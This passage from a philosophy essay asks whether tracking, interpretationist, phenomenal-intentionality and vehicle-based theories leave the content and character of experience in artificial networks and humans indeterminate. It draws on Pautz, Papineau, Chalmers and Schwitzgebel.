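Addition is the better interpretation if k is greater than 1, and the strange function is better if k is less than 1. Charity favours a high k for a schoolchild because the child is trying to add. The interpreter can't assume the same of GPT-J, because whether it is trying to add is what they want to find out. A defender of Lewis can say that k still has a correct value, but this needs an argument, since nothing inside GPT-J sets it.

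Ball also doubts that physical naturalness is enough to fix content, and Robert Williams and John Hawthorne argued in 2007 that it isn't. Seawater contains far more substances besides H₂O than a cup of tea does, yet we call seawater "water" and don't call tea "water". This isn't a distinction in physics, but "tea" still means tea. Colour may be similar. If surfaces reflect light in the same way for quite different physical reasons, as Balthazar pointed out, red isn't very natural by Lewis's standard. Naturalness might then favour some other content for R, and so a different experience.

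### Interpreting beliefs but not sensations

A representationalist could instead apply interpretationism only to beliefs and desires. In his 2020 book, Robert Williams combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretationism for thought. This is attractive because Tye and Dretske tie phenomenal character to sensory states, so indeterminacy in beliefs needn't make experience indeterminate.

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, gives an example that supports treating beliefs this way. Karl, who has no language, is starving and eating vanilla ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, the inner symbols that had meant "this tastes sweet" swap places with those that had meant "this tastes disgusting", but his experience and behaviour stay the same. If his beliefs were determined directly by his inner symbols, Karl would suddenly believe that the ice cream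 is disgusting. Pautz finds this absurd, since Karl is still enjoying the ice cream and an interpreter would say so.

Pautz also thinks that experience presents only colours, shapes, movements and similar features, never "rabbit" or "edible". If so, Quine's argument may affect what someone thinks about a rabbit without affecting how it looks to her. But he doesn't accept that tracking can settle sensory content. He imagines a planet where every black object has a smaller red object sealed inside it, and every white one has a green one, with each pair of colours linked by a fast chemical process. When Karl looks at a black object, he might be tracking the outer black or the inner red, and Pautz sees no physical fact that makes one answer correct. This is the distality problem again, so a representationalist who hands only beliefs to the interpreter still has to solve it. (Pautz's own solution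 lets consciousness fix sensory content first.)

Limiting interpretation to beliefs would also leave a text-only chatbot with very little to experience. Its inputs are tokens, and the states that most resemble beliefs about rabbits and capitals would be classed with beliefs rather than sensory states. A chatbot that also receives pictures has better candidates for sensory states, but the same doubts apply to them as to the states of the wolf classifier and the brickworks.

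### Looking inside

Engineers can examine a chatbot's insides far more thoroughly than anyone could examine Karl's. In what Chalmers calls *computational interpretation*, the interpreter tries to work out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. He calls the wider aim *propositional interpretability*, because knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. The same concepts are active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. The ideal result would be a *thought log*. For a chess program, one line might record the goal of winning, and the next a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

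This kind of access could rule out some of the rival interpretations of the pirate. Suppose researchers found a state that was active whenever the chatbot said "Canberra" and also when the pirate said "Sydney", and that removing it made the pirate sometimes name the right city by accident. The network would then be using the correct answer to choose a wrong one. That would favour interpreting the chatbot as a single system with a belief about Australia, rather than as a series of characters who each have their own.

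Access to a model's internals can also reveal that no tidy interpretation fits. Chalmers describes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located activations that helped a language model say the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then changed the model so that it said Rome. The changed model even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Knowing what the researchers changed may explain this pattern, but it doesn't settle whether the model believed that the tower was in Rome. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that interpreters can't do without behaviour. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, also starts with behaviour, noting that people ask questions because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. An inner state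 that played no part in producing such behaviour would be a poor candidate for a desire to know.

The philosophers' arguments are harder to answer by looking inside the network. To train a probe for "there is a rabbit", researchers label some examples true and others false. The labels for "there are undetached rabbit parts" would be the same, so training would produce the same probe. Putnam's permuted sentences also keep their truth values, so they would produce the same probes as the ordinary sentences. In each case, researchers choose between the contents only when they write down what the probe detects.

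Kripke's argument looks more vulnerable. GPT-J adds by rotating points around circles, and it seems to have no part that checks whether a number is larger than N. This is good evidence of how the network would handle larger numbers if it were extended in the obvious way. But Kripke anticipated the appeal to mechanisms. A real machine is finite and sometimes breaks down, and we need to know which function it is meant to compute before we can say which outputs are breakdowns or which extension is the obvious one. Simplicity favours addition, so examining the mechanism helps most when combined with something like Lewis's preference for natural contents.

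Chalmers accepts that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies, and he would combine these theories with information about what causes the states. He also considers extending thought logs to perception and consciousness, though he expects consciousness to be harder because logging it would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to it. For perception, he suggests that a log might have to give its reader an experience of redness, since words may not capture what the system represents. But whoever built the log would first have to know that redness was the right experience to give.

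## What experience there would be if several contents fitted equally well

Even an ideal interpreter may find that two contents fit a state equally well, and the same can happen on a tracking theory. Suppose the brickworks trained its colour-sorting network under lamps of a single colour, and nothing determines whether R, the state for red bricks, represents the surface or the light it reflects. The network's experience might then be of a brick or only of light.

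A representationalist could describe the result of such a tie in at least four ways: as one experience whose character is unsettled, as two experiences, as one experience with whatever content the candidates share, or as no experience.

### One experience with an unsettled character

Philosophers often reason about vague words with a method called *supervaluation*. Suppose a man has lost some of his hair, and nothing in the meaning of "bald" settles whether he is bald. We could make the word precise in many ways that respect its meaning, for instance by choosing the maximum number of hairs a bald man can have. A sentence counts as true if it is true under all of these precise meanings, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. So "He is bald" is neither true nor false, but "He is bald or he isn't" is true, because he falls on one side of the line wherever we draw it.

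R's candidate contents can serve as the different lines. Suppose a brown brick passes under a red lamp and sends the camera the same light that red bricks sent in training, and R becomes active.

| Statement | If R represents the surface | If R represents the light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "R represents a red surface" | true | false | neither |
| "R represents a certain kind of light" | false | true | neither |
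| "R represents one or the other" | true | true | true |
| "R represents both" | false | false | false |
| "The network has made a mistake" | true | false | neither |

So "surface or light" is true, although neither half is true by itself. If content fixes character, then the network has either an experience of a surface or one of light, and nothing settles which. Pautz similarly says of his planet of black objects with red insides that a tracking theorist could say someone looking at one definitely has either a blackish or a reddish experience, but that it is indeterminate which.

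Chalmers asks whether an indeterminate experience would be striped or superimposed. It would be neither, because neither candidate experience is of stripes or of a mixture. Indeterminacy also differs from blurriness, which is a definite way for things to look.

The method works only if we interpret related words consistently. If we take "represents" to mean R's relation to the surface, we must also take "is conscious of" to mean a relation to the surface. Otherwise the network could represent a surface while experiencing light, which would make representationalism false.

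The main objection is that such an experience is hard to believe in. We can describe every hair on a balding man's head and see why the meaning of "bald" doesn't settle whether he is bald, but nobody can describe an experience completely and still leave open whether it presents a brick. In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) accepts that nothing may settle whether a frog's brain state represents food or a black dot, but he calls radical indeterminacy in what an experience is like "incoherent".

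### Two experiences, or two subjects

A tracking theorist might instead say that R definitely has both contents. As Pautz points out, there are so many physical relations that R is bound to bear one to the surface alone and a very similar one to the light alone. If each relation is enough for an experience, the network has two experiences.

If one subject had both experiences at once, they would presumably combine. A combined experience of a surface and its light is easier to imagine than one of two colours in the same place, because people can often see that a white wall is in shadow. But people see this because their visual systems separate the wall's colour from the lighting. The network can't do that with only R, which is in the same state for a red brick in ordinary light and a brown brick under a red lamp.

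The theorist could keep the experiences apart by assigning them to two subjects in the same network. This may be less extravagant than it sounds, because a puzzle called the *problem of the many* suggests that materialists may have to accept extra subjects even in the human case. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates to be the cloud. Peter Unger extended the problem to people in *The Mental Problems of the Many*. If a person is a material object, many collections of atoms that differ only by an atom here or there are equally good candidates to be that person. Some of Unger's earlier arguments relied on the idea that such a tiny difference never separates a thinking being from an unthinking one. If that is right and one of the collections is conscious, so are all the others. Jonathan Simon calls this version "the hard problem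 of the many".

Unger argued that if there is only one subject in a chair, she isn't a material object, and he concluded that people are immaterial souls. Bynoe and Jones think he overreacted. They argue that his solution doesn't depend on the subject being immaterial, so philosophers who reject souls can adopt a view with the same structure. *Materialism and Mental Manyism* argues that materialism does imply millions of conscious subjects where we thought there was one.

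Materialists could try to accept this. David Lewis suggested that in everyday counting we treat almost identical clouds as one, and we could count the subjects in the chair the same way, since their experiences would be almost identical. The network is a harder case because its two subjects would share every part but have quite different experiences. We could count them as one network but not as having one experience.

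The number of experiences would also grow quickly. If R has four candidate contents (iron, surface, light and pixels) and a state for the brick's shape has three, the contents can combine in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. Ten states with two candidates each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The theorist could reduce the number by requiring each subject to use the same tracking relation for every state, but would have to explain why a subject couldn't mix relations.

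Perhaps the number of subjects need not be definite. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend this view in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, developing Daniel Dennett's attack on "the myth of selves as brain-pearls". *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* notes that if someone said a conference room contained "two and three-quarters" people, we would normally take it as a joke. But in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel suspects that subjects usually come one to a body only through an accident of vertebrate biology.

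*Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* describes someone on a wet park bench who sees trees, feels damp and remembers smaller trees from years ago, all as parts of one experience. In a machine whose parts are only loosely connected, the sight might be unified with the dampness, and the dampness with the memory, but not the sight with the memory. We could describe this as two subjects who share a feeling of dampness or as one subject who is not fully unified, and it isn't obvious that either description is better.

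This indefiniteness comes from how information moves around the machine, whereas R's tie concerns what a single state represents. The idea would apply to the brickworks if a robot arm used R to sort bricks, the camera used R to adjust its exposure, and the two systems shared little else. On a theory like Millikan's, R could then represent a surface for the arm and light for the camera, and each experience would belong to a different part of the machine. Without some division like this, the only reason to believe in a second subject is to save the theory.

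### A shared content, or no experience

The candidate contents may have something in common. Whether R represents a surface or light, it represents that something out there is red, if we use "red" broadly enough to cover both. The experience might present only this shared content. People seem to have an experience a little like this when they face the sun with their eyes shut and see red that doesn't seem to belong to any surface.

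The proposal would make R's content merely imprecise instead of indeterminate, but it needs a theoretical reason to give R the shared content, which is otherwise only a third candidate. That content, "red surface or red light", looks like the sort of disjunction that Tye and Schulte try to exclude.

The candidate contents can also share too little to make up an experience. Pautz imagines a man from Earth and a woman from a planet with a yellow sky. A giant lens around her planet makes the light from the sky blue by the time it reaches people's eyes, so the brain state that tracks blue in his species tracks yellow in hers. They have a daughter on a third planet, where nothing is blue or gives off blue light. One day her brain enters this state by itself, and she hallucinates a colour. Blue and yellow, the two candidates for what she experiences, have little in common except that something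 is coloured, and nobody can imagine an experience of a colour that is no colour in particular. If a chatbot's state could represent either the colour red or the contexts of the word "red", the candidates would share even less, leaving even less to experience.

Alternatively, a theorist could say that a state represents nothing unless exactly one content meets the theory's conditions. Tye said something similar about his simple creature's duplicate, whose receptors responded to several kinds of energy. The network would then definitely have no experience of red bricks or red light. But hardly any state would meet this requirement, so people would have few experiences or none. Even in Stazicker's example of the 10 cm line, it was slightly unsettled which range of lengths the visual state represented. A theorist could ignore small differences between candidate contents, but would then have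 to say how small, and it might be unsettled whether a network near the limit had an experience at all.

### Is the world unsettled, or only the word "represents"?

Every fact about R itself could be settled. Engineers could record its activation for every picture, every cause of that activation, and its whole training history. R definitely stands in one causal relation to surfaces and in a similar one to light. Only the word "represents" may be unsettled, because how people use it doesn't determine which relation it refers to. Someone could claim instead that the world is unsettled, so that even a complete description in perfectly precise language would leave R's content open. Tracking theorists have little reason to believe this, since they think content is one of these physical relations, and each of them definitely holds or doesn't.

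In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau applies the first idea to consciousness. He imagines a silicon being organised exactly like a person. When people are in pain, they have a physical property that depends on carbon chemistry and a structural property that the silicon being shares. Scientists can't find out which property is pain by asking the silicon being, because it would say "I'm in pain" in either case. The same problem arises over whether pain depends partly on a creature's history or only on what is inside it.

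Papineau thinks our concept of pain is too vague to refer to just one of the properties, and that there is no hidden fact about which one it refers to. He compares the concept to an Arctic people's word for whale oil after a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked the same. The way people had used the word didn't settle whether it applied to the new product.

If R is like this, deciding that it represents surfaces is like deciding to call the new product "whale oil". For a representationalist, though, the same decision would determine whether the network experiences a brick, and that doesn't seem to be a question about words. Papineau expects this reaction and blames it on a habit of thinking of experience as something beyond any material property. On his view, the silicon being "definitely feels as it does", and the only unsettled question is whether this feeling is similar enough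 to human pain to count as "pain". He says the same about the word "conscious".

José Luis Bermúdez objects that if phenomenal concepts refer vaguely, Papineau can't consistently claim that pain is identical to a material property. A supervaluationist can reply that "pain is a material property" can be true on every way of making "pain" precise, even if there is no particular property that pain definitely is. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) argues more generally that Papineau hasn't established that phenomenal concepts are vague.

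Even if Papineau is right, Tye and Dretske can't rely on his reassurance. They think that what the network's experience is like depends on what R represents. If they said that the network had a definite experience while R's content was unsettled, they would be admitting that something other than content determines what the experience is like.

### The same argument about people

A tracking theorist might accept unsettled experience in a network, since nobody has any idea what its experience would be like. Unsettled experience is harder to accept in people, but tracking theories seem to imply it there too.

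Suppose a jar of perfume spills and a woman notices the smell. Her state has at least two causes that it might represent, a chemical property of the molecules in the air and a pattern of activity in her olfactory system. Pautz compares her to a simple machine that detects perfume and has no experiences. He thinks nothing settles which of the corresponding causes the machine's state represents. If the physical facts are the only facts, he argues, nothing settles it for the woman either. It would then be unsettled whether a brain exactly like hers, formed by chance, would smell the perfume or smell nothing.

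The argument can be set out like this:

1. If a tracking theory is true, nothing settles which of several contents some human experiences have.
2. If content also fixes character, nothing settles what those experiences are like.
3. But what human experiences are like is settled.
4. So either tracking theories are false or content doesn't fix character.

Pautz supports the third claim by arguing that the woman can tell from her own case that she notices one quality and is definitely thinking about it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because "I am smelling exactly one quality" is true whether the quality is a property of the air or of her brain. She would be right to say it even if nothing settled which it was.

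Pautz has a better argument, which compares someone in our world with someone in a world where light consists of tiny Newtonian particles instead of photons but has the same effects on the eye. Red might be a disposition to reflect photons in certain proportions, or a more abstract disposition to reflect whatever plays the role of light. If red is the abstract disposition, someone looking at a tomato in the other world has the same experience as we do. If it is the disposition to reflect photons, her experience is unlike any colour experience we could have. A tracking theory that leaves this open implies that there is no fact about whether her experience is just like ours or completely alien, so even someone who had both experiences in turn couldn't know. Pautz thinks this is impossible.

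Tracking theorists could deny the first claim by insisting that one particular tracking relation is the relation of being conscious of something. Pautz objects that this choice would be arbitrary. On his planet, a person's relation to the black outside of an object is almost the same as her relation to the red inside, which is one step further back in the causal chain. Yet she is fully aware of the black and not at all aware of the red. He compares this to saying that you are now in a state almost exactly like this morning's headache, except that it isn't an experience.

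He adds an argument about knowledge. Someone who sees black, grey and white can tell that black is more like grey than like white. If the hidden colours are red, orange and green, she has nearly the same relation to them as to the colours she sees. Either this relation gives her a reason to believe that red is more like orange than like green, although she has never seen these colours, or the tiny difference between the two relations leaves her with no reason at all.

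A tracking theorist could reply that a small difference in definition sometimes matters a lot. The definition of "grandparent" adds only one step to that of "parent", but parents and grandparents have quite different duties. Pautz could answer that grandparents still have some duties, whereas people on his planet aren't aware of the red at all. The comparison shows that his principle about small differences needs care, but it doesn't explain why awareness should stop at one link in the chain.

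### Giving up tracking theories

Pautz concludes that being conscious of a quality is a basic relation between subjects and qualities, not a tracking relation or any other physical relation, although brain states may still give rise to it. He gives up the tracking account of content but keeps the link between content and character, since he still holds that an experience's character depends on the qualities the subject is aware of.

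Pautz also has evidence that doesn't depend on unusual planets. Doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain, while the intensity of pain rises in proportion to firing rates in many areas of the cortex. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, give the example of the sweetener aspartame, which tastes very different from some chemically similar molecules that have the same atoms arranged differently in space. In both cases, experience seems to follow what happens inside the body more closely than what the senses track. This evidence isn't decisive, because a tracking theorist can look for another external property that matches the experience better, or say that people misperceive. Hilbert and Klein (2014), in *No problem*, defend tracking theories against Pautz, though they don't believe those theories are true.

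*Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (Papineau 2023) objects that Pautz's basic relation explains nothing. Pautz's view implies that brain states with no physical connection to roundness can still give rise to experiences that represent roundness, which Papineau calls "a kind of magic". The objection is especially serious for artificial networks. On Pautz's view, it doesn't matter that several contents fit R equally well, but the view gives no way to work out which qualities R would make the network aware of. Researchers would have to find the principles that link physical states to experiences, and their evidence comes from people, whose brains may be too different from the network for that evidence to apply.

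### Letting consciousness fix the content

Horgan, Graham, Tienson and Mendelovici defend the *phenomenal intentionality* view, on which consciousness is the source of content, so a tie among tracking relations need not make experience unsettled. The first three argue for it on the grounds that people's thoughts have definite contents. They say Quine was right that physical facts can't supply these contents, so they must come from what thinking is like. On their account, thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz replies that they haven't ruled out the physical solutions, and that even if those fail, ordinary sensory experience might be enough to make thoughts definite. To show that people also need a special feeling of thinking, Horgan and his colleagues would have to show that a community with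 all our sensations, behaviour and language, but without that feeling, would have much less definite thoughts.

*Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* says that the claim that phenomenal intentionality explains determinacy is "largely programmatic" so far. It tries to fill in the details for perception by showing how attention, and the principles by which people see separate things as a group, change what an experience is like and so help fix its content.

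Mendelovici and Bourget defend explaining content in terms of consciousness against the complaint that doing so is unscientific. They argue that if consciousness is physical, then so is the explanation. If it isn't, then the world contains something nonphysical, and a theory of content can't be criticised for including it.

Papineau's objection is that he can't see how the feel of an experience could be about anything beyond itself. Mendelovici gives the example of a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that makes it seem to see a yellow ball. The brain is right by tracking standards, because the computer is in the state that usually causes such experiences. She thinks the brain is still mistaken, because the real world doesn't conform to how things seem to it. Papineau shares the intuition, but he finds no clear sense in which a ball could "conform" to the feel of an experience.

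On this approach, the network's experience would determine what R represents, rather than the other way around. If having R is like seeing a red surface, then R represents a red surface, whatever happened in training. But the approach doesn't say what would make having R like that. Something else, such as the network's physical states or the structure of its computation, has to settle this, and supporters of phenomenal intentionality disagree about what it is.

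### Character as a property of the vehicle

Papineau separates character from content completely, because he takes character to be intrinsic to the subject. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2023), he compares an experience to the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris". The same string of marks could have had a different meaning, or none. Block thinks experiences have "mental paint" in addition to their content, whereas Papineau says "it's all paint".

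His view makes R's tie harmless, because whether R represents surfaces, light or nothing makes no difference to what the network's experience is like. The drawback is that experience no longer seems to be essentially of anything. Pautz gives the example of seeing an orange move to the right. The brain activity involved isn't round, but he thinks that any correct account of the experience must mention roundness and movement to the right, just as any account of the Japanese flag must mention a circle.

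Papineau replies that we can't simply transfer the spatial properties of things to experiences. If a box looks further away than an orange, it is odd to say that one part of the experience is further away than another. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, but the same coin held at arm's length just covers it in both positions, so how big something looks can't simply be the size of a part of the experience. These are good reasons to deny that experiences are literally round or large. But Pautz claims only that they represent roundness, as Papineau recognises. Papineau has to deny that representing roundness is any part of what the experience is, and he accepts that this conflicts with common sense.

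Artificial networks raise a further difficulty, because R's vehicle has many intrinsic properties. It is a pattern of electric charges in a chip, and it is also a number in a calculation that another kind of chip could carry out. If character belongs to the charges, moving the network to different hardware could change its experience, but if it belongs to the calculation, the move would make no difference. Papineau faced the same choice over the silicon being's pain, and he would presumably say again that our concepts don't settle it. The network would feel however it feels, but it could still be unsettled whether this counted as an experience of red.

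### Doubting that human experience is so determinate

Schwitzgebel (2021) questions the assumption that human experience is always determinate, comparing consciousness to baldness and greenness, which have borderline cases. Someone waking from an anaesthetic goes from unconscious to conscious, and in between she may be only "kind of conscious".

Schwitzgebel develops the idea using *global workspace theory*, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. While you read, the sound of a distant car horn may stay in your auditory system. If you attend to it, it "ignites" and becomes available for speech, memory and planning. In people, ignition may almost always be all or nothing, just as it is almost always clear in basketball whether the ball has gone through the hoop. An artificial system could make information available to some processes and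 not others, leaving it indeterminate whether the information was conscious. Schwitzgebel then suggests that people may be more like this than they think. Sounds outside attention may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and introspection and memory may make experience seem more definite than it was.

This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on introspection, but his examples mostly concern whether someone has an experience, not which experience she has. Pautz can accept these examples. He allows that it may be unsettled exactly when a baby's experiences begin, and denies only that it could be unsettled what they are like once the baby has them. Someone half awake might be only kind of conscious of a red light, even though it is settled whether the light looks red or yellow to her.

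To support a tracking theory, Schwitzgebel would need cases in which someone definitely has an experience but nothing settles which of two quite different characters it has. Colours at the edge of vision don't clearly provide such cases. People are often unsure what those colours are, but their experience there could be imprecise, or they could be bad at describing it. And the argument about people needs only one clear example of an experience whose character is settled, such as that of someone looking directly at a ripe tomato in good light. Introspection may be unreliable about traffic noise, but it would have to be far more unreliable than Schwitzgebel suggests for it to be unsettled whether the tomato looks red to her or some colour no human has ever seen.
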